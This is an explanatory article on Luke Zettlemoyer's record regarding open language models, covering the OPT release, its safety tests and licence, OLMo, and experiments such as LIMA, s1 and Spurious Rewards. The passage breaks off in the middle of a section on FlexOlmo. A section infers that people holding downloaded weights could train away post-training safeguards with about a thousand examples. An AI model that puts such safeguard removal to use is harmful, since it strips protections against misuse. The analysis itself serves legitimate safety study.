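# Luke Zettlemoyer on open language models and safety

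## Who is Luke Zettlemoyer, and what has he said himself about open models?

Luke Zettlemoyer is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing. He is a professor at the University of Washington and a Senior Research Director at Meta. He is the last of nineteen authors on *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first very large language model that Meta offered to outside researchers.

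A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can then answer questions or write prose and computer code. Developers disagree about how much of such a model to release to the public. Part of the argument for releasing more is about safety, since researchers who cannot examine a model's inner workings have trouble finding out why it goes wrong. The main objection is misuse, meaning deliberate harm by a person using the model, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Zettlemoyer knows the issue from both a university, where few people can afford to train a very large model, and a company that can. His own remarks on it are few and short, and they concern research access far more than misuse.

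### From the university to Meta

Zettlemoyer studied at North Carolina State University, earned his doctorate at MIT and was a postdoctoral researcher in Edinburgh before joining the University of Washington in 2010. His early work was on semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a logical formula that a computer can act on. In 2018, according to the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2022), he and two students joined collaborators at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in presenting ELMo, an early demonstration of pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Other researchers could build what ELMo had learned about words into their own systems and adapt it to their own tasks. This kind of work requires that other researchers have access to the model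 one group has paid to pretrain.

Zettlemoyer spent about a year as a senior research manager at Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle created by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. There he led AllenNLP, the institute's natural language processing project. *Facebook escalates AI talent wars* (Boyle, 2018) reported that he left Ai2 in March 2018 and started at Facebook the following week. Later that year, Facebook announced that he would keep his professorship while working in its Seattle office, and described such double posts as common across FAIR, its fundamental AI research group. In the same announcement, Facebook credited progress to collaboration and "openly publishing research", so the lab he joined already publicly supported openness, at least for papers.

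Oren Etzioni, then Ai2's chief executive, criticized the move in an email to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, asking what ethics allowed a major corporation to go after a department's entire language faculty. He believed that Facebook's original offers would have taken 80 percent of the professors' time. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, rejected talk of a brain drain and wrote that the company set up part-time posts so that professors could keep doing sizeable research and teaching at their universities. This dispute over hiring and the later one over model weights both concern how much of the field's knowledge ends up inside a few firms.

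Zettlemoyer still lists both posts on his University of Washington page. Five of the former doctoral students he names there went first to Meta or Facebook. Three of his former students wrote theses whose titles suggest an interest in wider access: Tim Dettmers on "accessible foundation models", Victoria Lin on language models "for everyone", and Suchin Gururangan on decentralising large language models. The students' interests are not necessarily Zettlemoyer's, but decentralisation is also a theme of his own later projects.

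He is also an officer of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the international scholarly society for his field. His page lists his election as ACL president in 2024 among his honours. Strictly, he was elected vice-president-elect that year, for a term starting on 1 January 2025 (Zhao, *ACL 2024 Election Results*, 2024). The winner of that election serves four years, moving from vice-president-elect to vice-president, president and past president (ACL, *2024Q3 Reports*, 2024). The ACL lists him as vice-president for 2026, so he is due to be president in 2027.

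### Degrees of openness

People use the word "open" for several different arrangements, and a claim about open models can be true of one and false of another. All of them involve the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to the company's computers and get text back. The company can then monitor the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account, examine its inner workings and train it further, which can stop it from refusing harmful requests.

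An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whether or not the developer has published anything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. A researcher with only the weights can establish that a model repeats some falsehood. If the researcher also has the data and checkpoints, they can look for the falsehood in the training text and see roughly when in training the model began to repeat it.

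Ai2 emphasized this distinction in 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models. Hanna Hajishirzi, then senior director of AI at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, welcomed the release in a statement but added that it exposed an "unresolved debate over what constitutes meaningful openness in AI". She argued that progress needs open data, transparent training methods, intermediate checkpoints and shared evaluations as well as weights. GeekWire reported that OpenAI had been fairly forthcoming about the architecture, down to the number of layers. All OpenAI disclosed about the training data was a focus on science and engineering, coding and general knowledge. Hajishirzi contrasted the release with Ai2's own OLMo models.

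Zettlemoyer has written papers with Hajishirzi and supervised doctoral students jointly with her, but the objection is hers and Ai2's, and isn't evidence of his views. It is still useful for understanding his record, because he has worked on models from Meta and on one from the OLMo family, and "open" means different things in the two cases. A person who wants to misuse a model mainly needs the weights, while data and checkpoints chiefly help people who want to understand it. Going from open-weight to fully open therefore probably helps science a lot and adds comparatively little danger, whereas going from an API to downloadable weights affects both.

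In a gated release, the developer gives the weights only to applicants who meet stated conditions. Meta released OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, this way. It accepted requests from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, and released the model under a noncommercial licence. Susan Zhang, a research engineer at Meta, later explained that the company gave high priority to applicants who described their intended research in detail, and that staff screened each request by hand before sending a download link. Screening lets the developer choose who gets the first copies, but after that the developer depends on the licence and on the good faith of the people who hold them. A developer can also mix degrees of openness in one release, as Meta did by publishing the smaller OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, without screening.

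### His own words, by date

The Allen School quoted Zettlemoyer at some length in early 2022, when the ACL made him a Fellow. He thanked his students and collaborators and did not mention openness.

Zettlemoyer has come closest to addressing openness and misuse together in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the May 2022 Meta AI blog post that announced OPT, which he signed with Zhang and the research scientist Mona Diab. They argued that only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to large models, and that this held back everyone else's work on known faults such as bias and toxicity. Without direct access, they wrote, the job of detecting and reducing harm stays "in the hands of only those with sufficient capital". They mentioned misuse in only part of one sentence, giving its prevention as a reason for the noncommercial licence and the focus on research.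 They also hoped that the release would help the research community work out how to release models responsibly, which suggests that they thought the question was unsettled.

A text signed by three people is much closer to a personal view than one signed by nineteen. But the three presented the release as an expression of Meta AI's "commitment to open science", and a research director who writes on the company blog is writing for the company. The post shows that in 2022 Zettlemoyer publicly put his name to wide access for researchers, with restricted access to the largest model, but not whether he himself would have chosen that restriction or a looser or tighter one.

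That November he gave a talk at Princeton on whether language models would keep getting bigger, and how people would use them if they did. The abstract, on the page for Princeton University's *Large Language Models*, describes a purely technical talk. He proposed to cover sparse mixtures of experts, in which only a few specialised parts of a model work on any given input, along with better ways of prompting and new training signals from the structure of web pages. The only phrase that bears on access is about models "so big we can only afford to do inference", meaning models that researchers can run but cannot afford to train further for each task. This is a practical remark about cost, although the OPT announcement also gave cost as the reason researchers were shut out.

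On 9 October 2023 he was the guest on a machine-learning podcast, TWIML AI. In the notes to the episode, *Scaling Multi-Modal Generative AI with Luke Zettlemoyer* (2023), the producers listed the main topics as generative AI that handles both text and images, how training data shapes a model, and "the significance of open source and open science". Openness was therefore a subject of the interview in its own right, but the phrase is the producers' and doesn't show what he argued or which release policies he favours.

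In 2025 he gave keynotes at two of the main conferences in his field. The abstract for the first, in ACL's *Keynotes* (2025), is about getting more out of training data, but one clause touches on safety. He argued that nearly all of a model's advanced abilities come from pretraining, "even if effective alignment is still essential for controlling model behavior". Alignment here means the smaller, later training that shapes how a finished model behaves. He did not connect the point to the release of weights, and whether it has consequences for release depends on experiments that need separate discussion. MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, had a talk with the same title and abstract, *Rethinking Pretraining*, on its 2026 programme.

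The other keynote, at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), was also technical. In the abstract, part of COLM's *Keynotes and Panel* (2025), he compared two designs for models that produce text and images in any order. The organisers held a separate panel on open language models, for which the programme lists only the moderator, and Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic gave another keynote on the harms and risks of language models. Because conferences divide up subjects in this way, the absence of misuse from a talk about images isn't evidence of his views on it.

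In 2025, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences named Zettlemoyer a Senior Fellow in its AI2050 fellowship programme. The project description in Schmidt Sciences' *Luke Zettlemoyer* begins by criticising the leading language models as "monolithic". It says their developers assume that the best results will always come from "a single very large model trained by a centralized authority" on all the available data. Zettlemoyer's project challenges that assumption. According to the description, breaking the monolith could improve performance, "open up the development process" and lead to more responsible use of data.

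This is an argument for opening up development so that more people can take part in building a model, whereas the OPT post defended opening the weights so that more people can have the model once it exists. Either can happen without the other. One company can build a model privately and then publish the weights, and a dozen institutions could in principle build one together and not release it. The description is partly in the third person ("Zettlemoyer's project") and partly in the first ("We propose"), so the fellowship's staff may have helped with the wording, but the substance matches what he teaches under his own name.

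Zettlemoyer set out the same programme in *Rethinking Pretraining*, his slides for a University of Washington course in spring 2026. One slide, headed "A Decentralized Future", shows a modular model that several parties build together, each at its own pace. Another lists the drawbacks of training a whole model on all the data at once, including the safety concern that this "increases risk" because nobody can remove an unwanted body of text from the model afterwards. The study he cites for this is about toxic output, so the risk he had in mind was a model's own bad behaviour more than deliberate misuse.

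The most direct sentence he has written about openness comes near the end of those slides: "Code and models are open, anyone can study these right now!" It closes a list of unsolved problems with two new designs, the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads raw bytes where other models read fragments of words, and FlexOLMo, which combines parts that different groups have trained separately. Earlier in the lecture he had pointed students to Meta's public code repository for the first and to Ai2's website for the second. In context, he is inviting students to work on these problems, and the sentence shows that he considers public code and weights a real advantage for research. He was speaking of two research models, though, and the slides don't extend the point to the most capable models any company has. The timetable, University of Washington's *CSED 503, Spring 2026* (2026), also has one evening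 for the safety of language models and another for AI ethics, but the session titles don't show his opinions on either subject.

How much these sources show about Zettlemoyer's own view depends on who was speaking. His slides and abstracts are the best evidence, but only on the narrow subjects they cover. A joint paper is evidence of what he was willing to sign, but when it has nineteen authors, an outsider cannot tell which sentences he wrote, argued against or barely noticed. Statements by his employer, Meta, or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, are evidence of company policy, which Zettlemoyer may share, dislike or consider someone else's responsibility.

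## What case did the OPT paper make for releasing weights, and how did it treat misuse?

In the OPT paper, Zhang and colleagues made a much fuller case for openness than Zettlemoyer and his two co-signatories had room for in the blog announcement. All nineteen authors share responsibility for the paper, but its list of contributions credits only Moya Chen, Stephen Roller, Susan Zhang and Zettlemoyer with the writing. It credits others with the tests for bias and toxicity, and assigns "responsible AI conduct" to Mona Diab and Zhang. Zettlemoyer therefore helped write the argument, but nothing shows who chose the release terms.

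### From cost to scrutiny

The argument begins with the cost of training. Meta wanted to match GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Training OPT-175B used 992 Nvidia A100 chips, and over two months hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Hardly any university could pay for that, so most researchers could only study models that someone else had trained. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API but did not release the weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such restrictions had limited researchers' "ability to study how and why these large language models work". Meta's announcement of OPT included the same complaint.

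The OPT paper also argued that the research community as a whole should define terms such as risk, harm and toxicity, and that it can do so only when models are available for study. On this view, a company that tests its own model in private has better tools and also decides what counts as a fault.

The OPT paper's own evaluations illustrate the problem with APIs. The researchers had to test GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and on one reading-comprehension task they could not reproduce OpenAI's published results. When GPT-3 did badly at recognising hate speech, they suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls to the version it sold, but they had no way to check.

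The paper conflates three benefits that can occur separately. Reproducibility means that another team can check a result. Academic access means that a laboratory without a large budget can experiment on a large model. Outside scrutiny means that people with no stake in the model look for its faults. A professor could use OPT to build a translation system without looking for faults in it, and an auditor could thoroughly examine a model they had no means of rebuilding. Joelle Pineau, then director of Meta AI's research labs, expected researchers to build applications on OPT at modest cost and also to "pull it apart" to find its flaws, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022).

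The safety argument for releasing the weights is that researchers can then scrutinize the model, but they don't need to download the weights to do that. Two weeks after the release, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, pointed out that a developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers work on them there. This gives researchers much deeper access than an API does, and the developer can still see what they do. The OPT paper shows that an ordinary API is too limited for serious study, but it does not consider this option.

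The OPT paper also gave energy savings as a reason to release the weights, since other groups would not have to train the same model again. It estimated OPT-175B's carbon emissions at 75 tons, compared with an outside estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3, and estimated that trial runs and downtime roughly doubled its own figure. This is a good reason to share a finished model, though hosted access would save the same energy.

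*Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates that OPT-175B and BLOOM, a similar open model from the BigScience project, would at least double the output of relevant research. This is partly because running a model costs so much less than training one. But the analysis also judges that APIs already served much of the research into how models behave. The weights let outside researchers retrain the model freely and, for some methods, look inside it. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that the case for releasing weights is strongest for research on a model's internals and weaker for research that only needs its answers.

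### What the safety tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B for harmful tendencies and compared it with Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3 on OpenAI's API. In the hate-speech test, the model had to identify whether a statement was racist or sexist. The F1 score combines how many hateful statements a model catches with how often the statements it flags are hateful, and a perfect score is 1. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one closer to a stereotype than the other, and records which one the model assigns a higher probability. StereoSet is similar but also has a combined score that accounts for the model's language ability.

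| Test | Better score | GPT-3 (Davinci) | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, no examples given (F1) | Higher | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Hate speech, several examples, yes or no (F1) | Higher | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score | Lower | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| StereoSet, combined score | Higher | 60.8 | 60.0 |

OPT detected hate speech better than GPT-3 but showed somewhat more stereotyping on CrowS-Pairs, where it did better only on religion. The two models scored nearly the same on StereoSet. To test for toxicity, the team had the model continue each of 10,000 opening phrases 25 times and measured how toxic the continuations were. OPT produced toxic text more often than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. The team suspected that the large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in OPT's training data made it both better at detecting abuse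 and more likely to produce it.

The OPT paper compared OPT's safety in conversation with that of open-source chatbots instead of GPT-3. On sensitive topics that the test labels "unsafe", OPT scored 0.567 and BlenderBot 1 scored 0.250, where lower is safer. BlenderBot 1 is a much smaller model that Meta had tuned on selected dialogues. The paper concluded that anyone building a chatbot on OPT should first tune it in the same way.

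The OPT paper openly reports that the model has a "high propensity to generate toxic language", even when given fairly innocuous prompts. The first release left out known remedies because the aim was to replicate GPT-3. The paper judges the technology "premature for commercial deployment", but publishing the model is consistent with its argument that these faults are a reason to let more people study them.

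These tests all measure what the model does wrong by itself, not how much it would help a person who wanted to write a thousand fake news stories. The paper hardly discusses deliberate misuse. It does remark that "adversarial prompts are trivial to find", but that is about provoking toxic output. The danger it takes seriously is a company putting a flawed model into a product too early, and it explains the noncommercial licence as a way to have researchers measure the model's limits before companies deployed it widely. In the announcement, however, Zettlemoyer and his co-signatories said the licence was also there to prevent misuse.

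### What the conditions could prevent

Meta's terms addressed that danger better than they addressed misuse. The paper restricted access to OPT-175B but promised the smaller models, with up to 66 billion parameters, to anyone. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), which also covered the smaller models, allowed only noncommercial research. It prohibited military and nuclear purposes, surveillance (including research on surveillance), biometric processing and anything illegal. Because these clauses restrict only what licensees may do, a scientist at a defence ministry could in principle have applied to study bias. The agreement has no specific clause on disinformation or fraud, so Meta would have had to rely on the general ban on illegal uses.

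A licence of this kind works well against a company with something to lose in a Californian court, but does little against an anonymous person who does not mind breaking a contract. Meta could terminate a person's right to use the file at any time, but that would not remove the file from their computer. On a plain reading, the agreement even let licensees pass copies to others for noncommercial research if they included the licence.

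The application process was a stronger barrier, at least for the largest model. In Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), Susan Zhang reported more than 4,500 requests by late July. By then Meta had approved 668 organisations and other applicants in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. It favoured people who linked to earlier publications and wrote from an institutional email address. These checks probably kept out casual troublemakers, but Meta could not tell from them what an approved applicant would do with the model.

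Alpa, a system for training and running very large models, shows how far access could spread. Its developers offered free, unlimited text from OPT-175B to anyone who visited their website, using older chips from a university in Abu Dhabi and a Berkeley laboratory. They warned visitors that "no safety measures are in place". It is debatable whether this broke Meta's ban on production use, but visitors needed no approval from Meta. They didn't have the weights, so they could not retrain the model, and Alpa's developers could switch the service off.

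Hardware was a bigger obstacle to running OPT-175B independently than any contract could be. Each of the 175 billion weights takes up two bytes, so the model needs about 350 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips, or 22 of the 16-gigabyte chips that Alpa used as its example. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a report from the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run a model of this class independently once OPT-175B and BLOOM were available. That is a small number compared with the people who could use an API, but much larger than the staff of a few laboratories. The protection that hardware requirements provide also weakens as chips improve and get cheaper.

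### How other researchers received it

Most of the early comment was favourable. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of large language models, praised the transparency of the release in MIT Technology Review's *Meta has built a massive new language AI* (2022). Percy Liang of Stanford called the release "an exciting step towards opening new opportunities in research", according to Slator's *Meta Open Sources Its Latest Large Language Model*. Liang had some connection to the project, as the OPT paper thanks him and his colleague Rishi Bommasani for discussions of responsible release.

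Liang welcomed the release, but he and his colleagues also thought it a problem for each developer to set its own release policy, because one company releasing an unsafe model could harm everyone. They proposed a review board drawn from universities, industry and civil society. A researcher would submit a short proposal with a plan for handling ethical and security risks, and the board would recommend whether to grant access. The developer would still make the final decision, but everyone could see when it went against the board's advice. Meta had called its announcement "Democratizing access", and Liang and his co-authors in effect replied that democracy "is not just about transparency and openness" and also requires fair procedures for deciding together.

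Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, objected that the release was not open enough. EleutherAI, a loose association of researchers, had released an open model with 20 billion weights that February. Leahy told IEEE Spectrum that the training logbook was "very welcome" and, as far as he knew, unprecedented. But he said that a model available only on request and under a noncommercial licence "falls short of truly open". Meta's screening rules partly support his objection, because an independent researcher may have neither publications nor an institutional address.

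Others also praised the logbook, in which the on-call engineers recorded crashes, restarts and changes of plan as they happened. It runs to 114 pages, according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, thought such information might end up being more useful to researchers than the model itself, the university's *ICS News Archive* reported. Part of the reason is that anyone can read a logbook, while running the model takes computing resources that many researchers lack. Maarten Sap of Ai2, quoted in *GPT-Free*, said he would love to use OPT-175B but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure". The logbook is also of little use to a propagandist, although it could help a well-funded group train its own model.

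Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, warned readers to expect harmful content both from the model and from applications that researchers would build on it. Slator reported that Pineau conceded "a non-zero risk in terms of harm" but said that withholding a model because it might be dangerous was "not a research mindset". That describes an attitude and does not answer Mitchell's warning. The mathematician Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, gave a better answer on Meta's behalf. OpenAI had defended its API partly on the grounds that it could respond to misuse. Giansiracusa noted that the API's cheapest version already produced 10,000 words for about a penny, so open weights would hardly make propaganda cheaper. He was right about price, but OpenAI could close a propagandist's account, and Meta had no equivalent.

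### OLMo as a test of reproducibility

The OPT authors said they wanted to enable "reproducible and responsible research at scale". Other teams could repeat a test on the same weights, and they could use the code and logbook to follow how Meta had built the model. Rebuilding it would have been harder. In a standard questionnaire, the authors answered "Not at this time" when asked whether they would distribute the training data. The five source collections were public, but Meta had filtered them, removed duplicates and cut the Reddit threads down to their longest chains of comments. Another team would have had to redo all of that, with no guarantee of getting the same 180 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads.

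Two years later Zettlemoyer, this time listed under his university affiliation, was one of 43 co-authors on a paper that removed this obstacle. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) released the full training corpus along with the weights, the code and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints. It also supplied tools that show which text the model saw at each step of training. Researchers can therefore trace a fault in OLMo back to the training text, whereas OPT's users had to guess where that model's faults came from.

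Ai2 also published the data and code for OLMo's later tuning. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, the untuned model gave toxic text 81.4 percent of the time. Training on example instructions and answers reduced that to 14.4 percent, and further training on preferred answers reduced it to 1.7 percent. Outsiders can repeat both steps and try to find out which examples reduced the toxicity. They can also download the untuned model and use it without the safety training.

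This openness came with smaller models. The larger OLMo models had 7 billion weights, a twenty-fifth as many as OPT-175B, so they could not provide the access at the largest scale that the OPT paper called for. Ai2 has continued the series with OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and in spring 2026 Zettlemoyer was directing his students to FlexOLMo, a later related model.

The two papers differ most sharply over the licence. Groeneveld and colleagues used Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and has none of Meta's bans on particular uses. Unlike the OPT authors, they addressed harmful use directly in their ethics statement. They accepted that people might use the models in unintended and harmful ways, but expected openness to speed up work on remedies. They added that comparable models were already available under very permissive licences, and that a stricter licence "would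 not remove the overall risk in the field".

This argument is persuasive for a 7-billion-weight model in 2024, because anyone put off by a strict licence could have downloaded a rival. The OPT paper could not have used it in May 2022, when the largest comparable open model, EleutherAI's, was about a ninth the size of OPT. The argument also gets easier to make with every release, because each new open model gives the next developer a reason to be less strict. It gives no guidance to the first developer to release a more capable model.

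## What do his later experiments imply about the benefits and risks of open weights?

The added danger of releasing a more capable model depends partly on where its abilities come from and how easily someone with the weights can change what it does with them. Zettlemoyer's work since OPT is relevant to both. He argues that almost everything a large language model can do comes from pretraining. In his 2026 slides, he noted that a modern model reads about 15 trillion tokens in pretraining and asked what more it could learn from much less than another trillion.

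He still considers post-training, the smaller training that follows, essential for controlling how a model behaves, as in the keynote abstract that ACL published. In the slides he asked whether his view made careful post-training unnecessary and answered "Absolutely not!" He thinks post-training mostly exposes and controls abilities the model probably already has. He is less sure about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. He allowed that recent, very large-scale reinforcement learning might suggest the opposite of his claim, but wrote that the "jury is still out in my opinion".

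### A thousand examples

The earliest experiment he cites for the claim is in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion weights that had only been pretrained, and trained it further on 1,000 requests paired with good answers. Most of the pairs came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

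Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial systems. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65 percent. LIMA also beat a version of LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. The experiment shows that a small amount of good data can produce a decent assistant. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because the workers judged which answer they preferred, not whether the model had learned to do something difficult.

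LIMA also included a small safety test. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the team wrote answers that refused them in whole or in part and explained why. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Thirty prompts are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results suggest that a handful of examples can teach a model to refuse some unsafe requests, though far from all of them.

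In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematical, and used Google's Gemini API to get a reasoning trace (the written steps leading to an answer) for each one. They then chose 1,000 difficult, varied and well-formatted examples and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A footnote credits Zettlemoyer and Weijia Shi with proposing the 1,000-example subset, so his contribution to this joint paper is on record.

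The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. One of the tests was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students. The original Qwen model solved 8 of the problems and the retrained model solved 15. It solved 17 when the team also used "budget forcing", which stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. Training on all 59,000 traces gave little or no further improvement. Only about 54 percent of the 1,000 traces reached a correct answer, which suggests that the model was learning how to work through problems more than it was learning facts. The team hypothesized that the ability to reason was already present and that the extra training "just activates it".

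Muennighoff and colleagues had reported that scores rise steadily as the model reasons for longer. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) found that this pattern came largely from cutting the model's reasoning short at the lower end. This weakens the case for budget forcing, which accounts for two of the nine extra AIME problems, but not for the 1,000 traces, which account for the other seven.

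### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. In this kind of training, a model normally earns a point when a program confirms that its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The team replaced this reward with progressively worse ones, including one that rewarded only wrong answers and one that gave out points at random. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 percent before the training, improved with every reward.

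| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo models gained almost nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code above 90 percent. Just making the model begin its answer by saying it would use Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct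 from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, because Llama did not already have this useful tendency.

It is surprising that random rewards have any effect. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to a bias in how the training algorithm limits the change one update can make to the probability of an answer. This bias favours whatever the model already tends to do. They concluded that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In his slides from that spring, Zettlemoyer is more cautious about the cause ("Not exactly clear why") and notes that the effect does not hold for every model.

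*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that Qwen had already seen the benchmark questions in pretraining. Some of Shao and colleagues' own numbers fit this. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training data, reward signals other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training questions that are absent from the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, and still attributes the effect of random rewards to the algorithm, which changes how varied the model's answers are. On either account, the gain came from something the model acquired in pretraining, though memorised answers would hardly count as an ability.

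There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than this. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Qwen's use of code rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. They took this as a sign that the model was learning something real. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut reasoning errors on MATH-500 from 26.6 percent of answers to around 20 percent. Badly formatted answers with sound reasoning were rare from the start, so better formatting cannot explain the gain. This shows that post-training can improve the reasoning in a model's answers, but it does not refute Zettlemoyer, since a model may make fewer errors by using an existing ability more reliably.

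Shao and colleagues limited their suggestion to the amounts of computing that open-source projects use for post-training. The experiments therefore support the pretraining claim best when post-training uses little computing, and don't settle what a large company can achieve with much more. Post-training on the smaller scale matters most for the debate over release, because people who download a model can afford it.

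### What the researchers needed the weights for

These experiments are evidence for the OPT paper's argument that outside researchers need access to the models themselves. LIMA is the weakest example, because most of its team worked at Meta and used a Meta model. The other two teams, from universities and Ai2, worked on models that Alibaba, Meta and Ai2 had paid to pretrain.

Some of this work would have been possible without downloadable weights. Muennighoff and colleagues could in principle have done their training through an API that let customers retrain a model, although budget forcing needs control over when the model stops reasoning. Shao and colleagues needed more access, because they removed the limit from the training algorithm to see whether the effect of random rewards would disappear, and ran the experiment under the same conditions on three developers' models. *Spurious Rewards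 Paradox* (2026) goes further, searching Qwen for the layers where training with random rewards takes effect. A developer could host such work on its own computers, as Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, but Shao and colleagues' comparison would have required three competing developers to agree.

The practical benefit was a correction to the field. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues showed that on those models even a meaningless reward can look like a successful method, and they advised others to check their results on several model families.

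Weights alone could not settle the dispute over memorised questions, because that would require searching Qwen's pretraining text, which Alibaba has not published in full. Shao and colleagues hoped that OLMo's open training data would help later researchers find out where a model's reasoning habits come from. Muennighoff and colleagues called their model "fully open", but this applied only to what they had added, because the model inherits Qwen's undisclosed pretraining. In their impact statement, they complained that the leading reasoning models lacked transparency and presented open work on reasoning as a benefit to society, but did not discuss misuse.

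### The weak point of safeguards

The results also suggest a safety risk, though this is an inference from the experiments, not a statement by Zettlemoyer. If 1,000 examples can reshape how a model behaves, people who download the weights may be able to train away the safeguards that a developer added in post-training. The model would then still have the knowledge it used to withhold, if its capabilities come from pretraining.

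Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) gives some general support for the idea that safeguards could weaken by accident when a well-meaning user adapts a model to a new job. It reports that in standard post-training, behaviours such as refusing unsafe requests get tangled up with others, so changing one tends to break others.

The experiments support the inference only indirectly. None of the three teams tried to remove a safeguard. Zhou and colleagues began with a model that had not been post-trained, so it had no safeguards from post-training to remove, and the main tests of s1 were in mathematics and science. Cheap retraining also helps people who want a safer model, as LIMA's 13 examples showed, but it makes only their own copies safer.

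Keeping weights private does not fully contain a model's capabilities either. Google had not released Gemini's weights, yet 1,000 traces from its API were enough to nearly double a public model's score on the AIME. Google could still close the API account used to collect the traces.

If abilities come from the pretraining data, a developer who wants a lasting limit on a released model has to control what goes into that data or be able to remove some of it later. Most of Zettlemoyer's work on removing data has been about data rights and flexibility, with misuse a minor concern at most.

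### A model with removable parts

In an ordinary model, every piece of training text can affect all the weights. Zettlemoyer warns in his slides that training this way "increases risk" because an unwanted domain, or type of text, stays in the model permanently. His alternative is to build a model from separate experts, each trained on one body of data. His AI2050 project is based on the same idea.

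In his slides, he traces the idea through two earlier designs. DEMix (2021) gave each domain its own expert and used a fixed rule to choose between them. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) sorted a large body of text into clusters, trained a copy of the same starting model on each cluster, and combined the copies. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which Zettlemoyer co-authored, extended this to data that its owners will not hand over, such as hospital or company records.

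FlexOlmo starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert that starts out identical to the public one, and trains only the new expert on the private data. Because every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, the new experts can work together even though their owners never pool data.

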